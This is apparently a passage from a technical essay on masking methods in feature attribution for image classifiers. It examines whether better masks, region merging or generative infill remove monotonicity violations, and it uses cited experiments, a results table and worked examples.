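Vision transformers offer a way to avoid retraining. They process an image as a set of patches, called tokens, so an experimenter can drop the hidden tokens instead of painting over them. In tests by Jain and colleagues, a small vision transformer kept most of its predictions when tokens were dropped, and retraining made little difference. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar examples in which a ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked images. The advantage comes from dropping the tokens, not just from using a transformer, since a vision transformer's deletion rankings were as unreliable as the ResNet's when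 Picard and colleagues replaced pixels in its input.

Another repair, which takes less compute, is to correct the model's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear correction of the logits was enough to reduce the bias in its experiments, although it may not be enough for every kind of model. But reducing the bias does not necessarily reduce the number of violations. In a two-class model, for example, adding a fixed amount to each logit cannot change the sign of any gain, because the probability still rises and falls with the difference between the two logits.

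### Do violations survive a better mask?

No published experiment seems to have counted negative gains before and after such a repair. Jain and colleagues counted changed predictions, which can occur in a monotone model and be absent from a non-monotone one.

Ren and colleagues came closer by measuring the total strength of the effects of single patches and groups in partly masked images, relative to the original images. They subtracted the effects found in white noise and ignored the signs. The results for 20 images from each data set were:

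| Mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible values given the visible patches | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On MNIST, masking with zeros left or created more effects than the original digits contained. The learned baseline did best, but Ren and colleagues had trained it to suppress the effects of small groups, which is close to what the test measures. The test does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones, so it does not show whether the better masks removed negative gains.

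The deletion losses reported by Covert and colleagues imply that some violations occurred. Guessing blindly among ten equally common digits gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and a well-trained surrogate should have roughly that loss when every pixel is hidden. If the response were monotone, no partly visible digit could have a higher loss. Yet with the surrogate-based ranking, the loss averaged 3.15 on the surrogate and 3.73 on the new model. For at least some digits, the remaining pixels must have pushed the score of the true digit below that of a blind guess.

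Both networks had trained with missing pixels, so unfamiliar masks are an unlikely explanation. Overfitting of the ranking to the surrogate's errors also can't fully explain the second result, because the ranking was produced without the new model. The losses don't show how common these violations are, since a few digits with very high losses could account for the excess, and the ranking is designed to remove the most helpful pixels first.

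### Larger regions

Another possible repair is to merge regions. Gu and colleagues did so in three extreme cases, and PhaseWin caught up with greedy search in all three. One was a wrong prediction by CLIP ViT-L/14, and the other two were correct predictions by CLIP ResNet-101. They compared the searches' curves but did not count violations.

Larger regions reduce the number of edges, but they also make violations harder to see. Merging the dog's head with the fence gives one region with a gain of 0.30, and the paw has a gain of 0.10. The response is now monotone, but only because the fence is no longer a separate region. With a single region covering the whole photograph, the response is monotone whenever the full image scores at least as high as the fully masked one. A drop in violations after merging therefore doesn't show that the mask caused them.

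Merging can still help greedy search, as it would for regions a and b in the decoy example, but only if the division happens to match the groups the model uses.

### What a perfect infill would leave

Another reply is to fill hidden regions with realistic content from a generative model. Picard and colleagues object that this may restore the evidence the mask was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the snow is hidden, the generator fills the region with more snow. They instead propose masking with an image optimised so that the network's last internal features are close to zero. This mask removes more information than the usual masks at the same level of unfamiliarity, but it has to be optimised separately for each model.

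A perfect infill would average the model's output over everything the hidden regions could plausibly contain. This would remove the effects of black patches and artificial edges. It would also remove the arbitrary choice between black and grey in the linear example, because the data would determine the hidden values.

Interactions would remain. XOR is still not submodular when its hidden bits are averaged out, and it is also not monotone when 1s are rare, as in the earlier example of two matching bits.

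Negation would also cause violations in an ideal predictor. Suppose half of all film reviews are negative, and "good" follows "not" in one out of ten reviews that contain it. If "not good" always means a negative review and "good" without "not" always means a positive one, revealing "good" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.50 to 0.10. Revealing "not" then raises it to 1. Evidence for a rival class has a similar effect, such as when revealing more of an image of a dog shows a cat beside it. An ideal predictor's score must sometimes fall, unless it never changes.

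A perfect infill can also introduce violations that a fixed mask would not show. Suppose a classifier looks only at the animal's head and ignores the fence. Half of the photographs show dogs, but only 30% of those with a fence do. Once the fence is visible, the infill produces fewer dog heads, and the average score for "dog" falls from 0.50 to 0.30. With a black mask, revealing the fence would not change the score. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of removal can make a feature look important even if the model does not use it, and suggest other approaches for studying how the model computes its output. The violation in this example comes from the correlation between fences and dogs in the data, not from the mask or the model's use of the fence.
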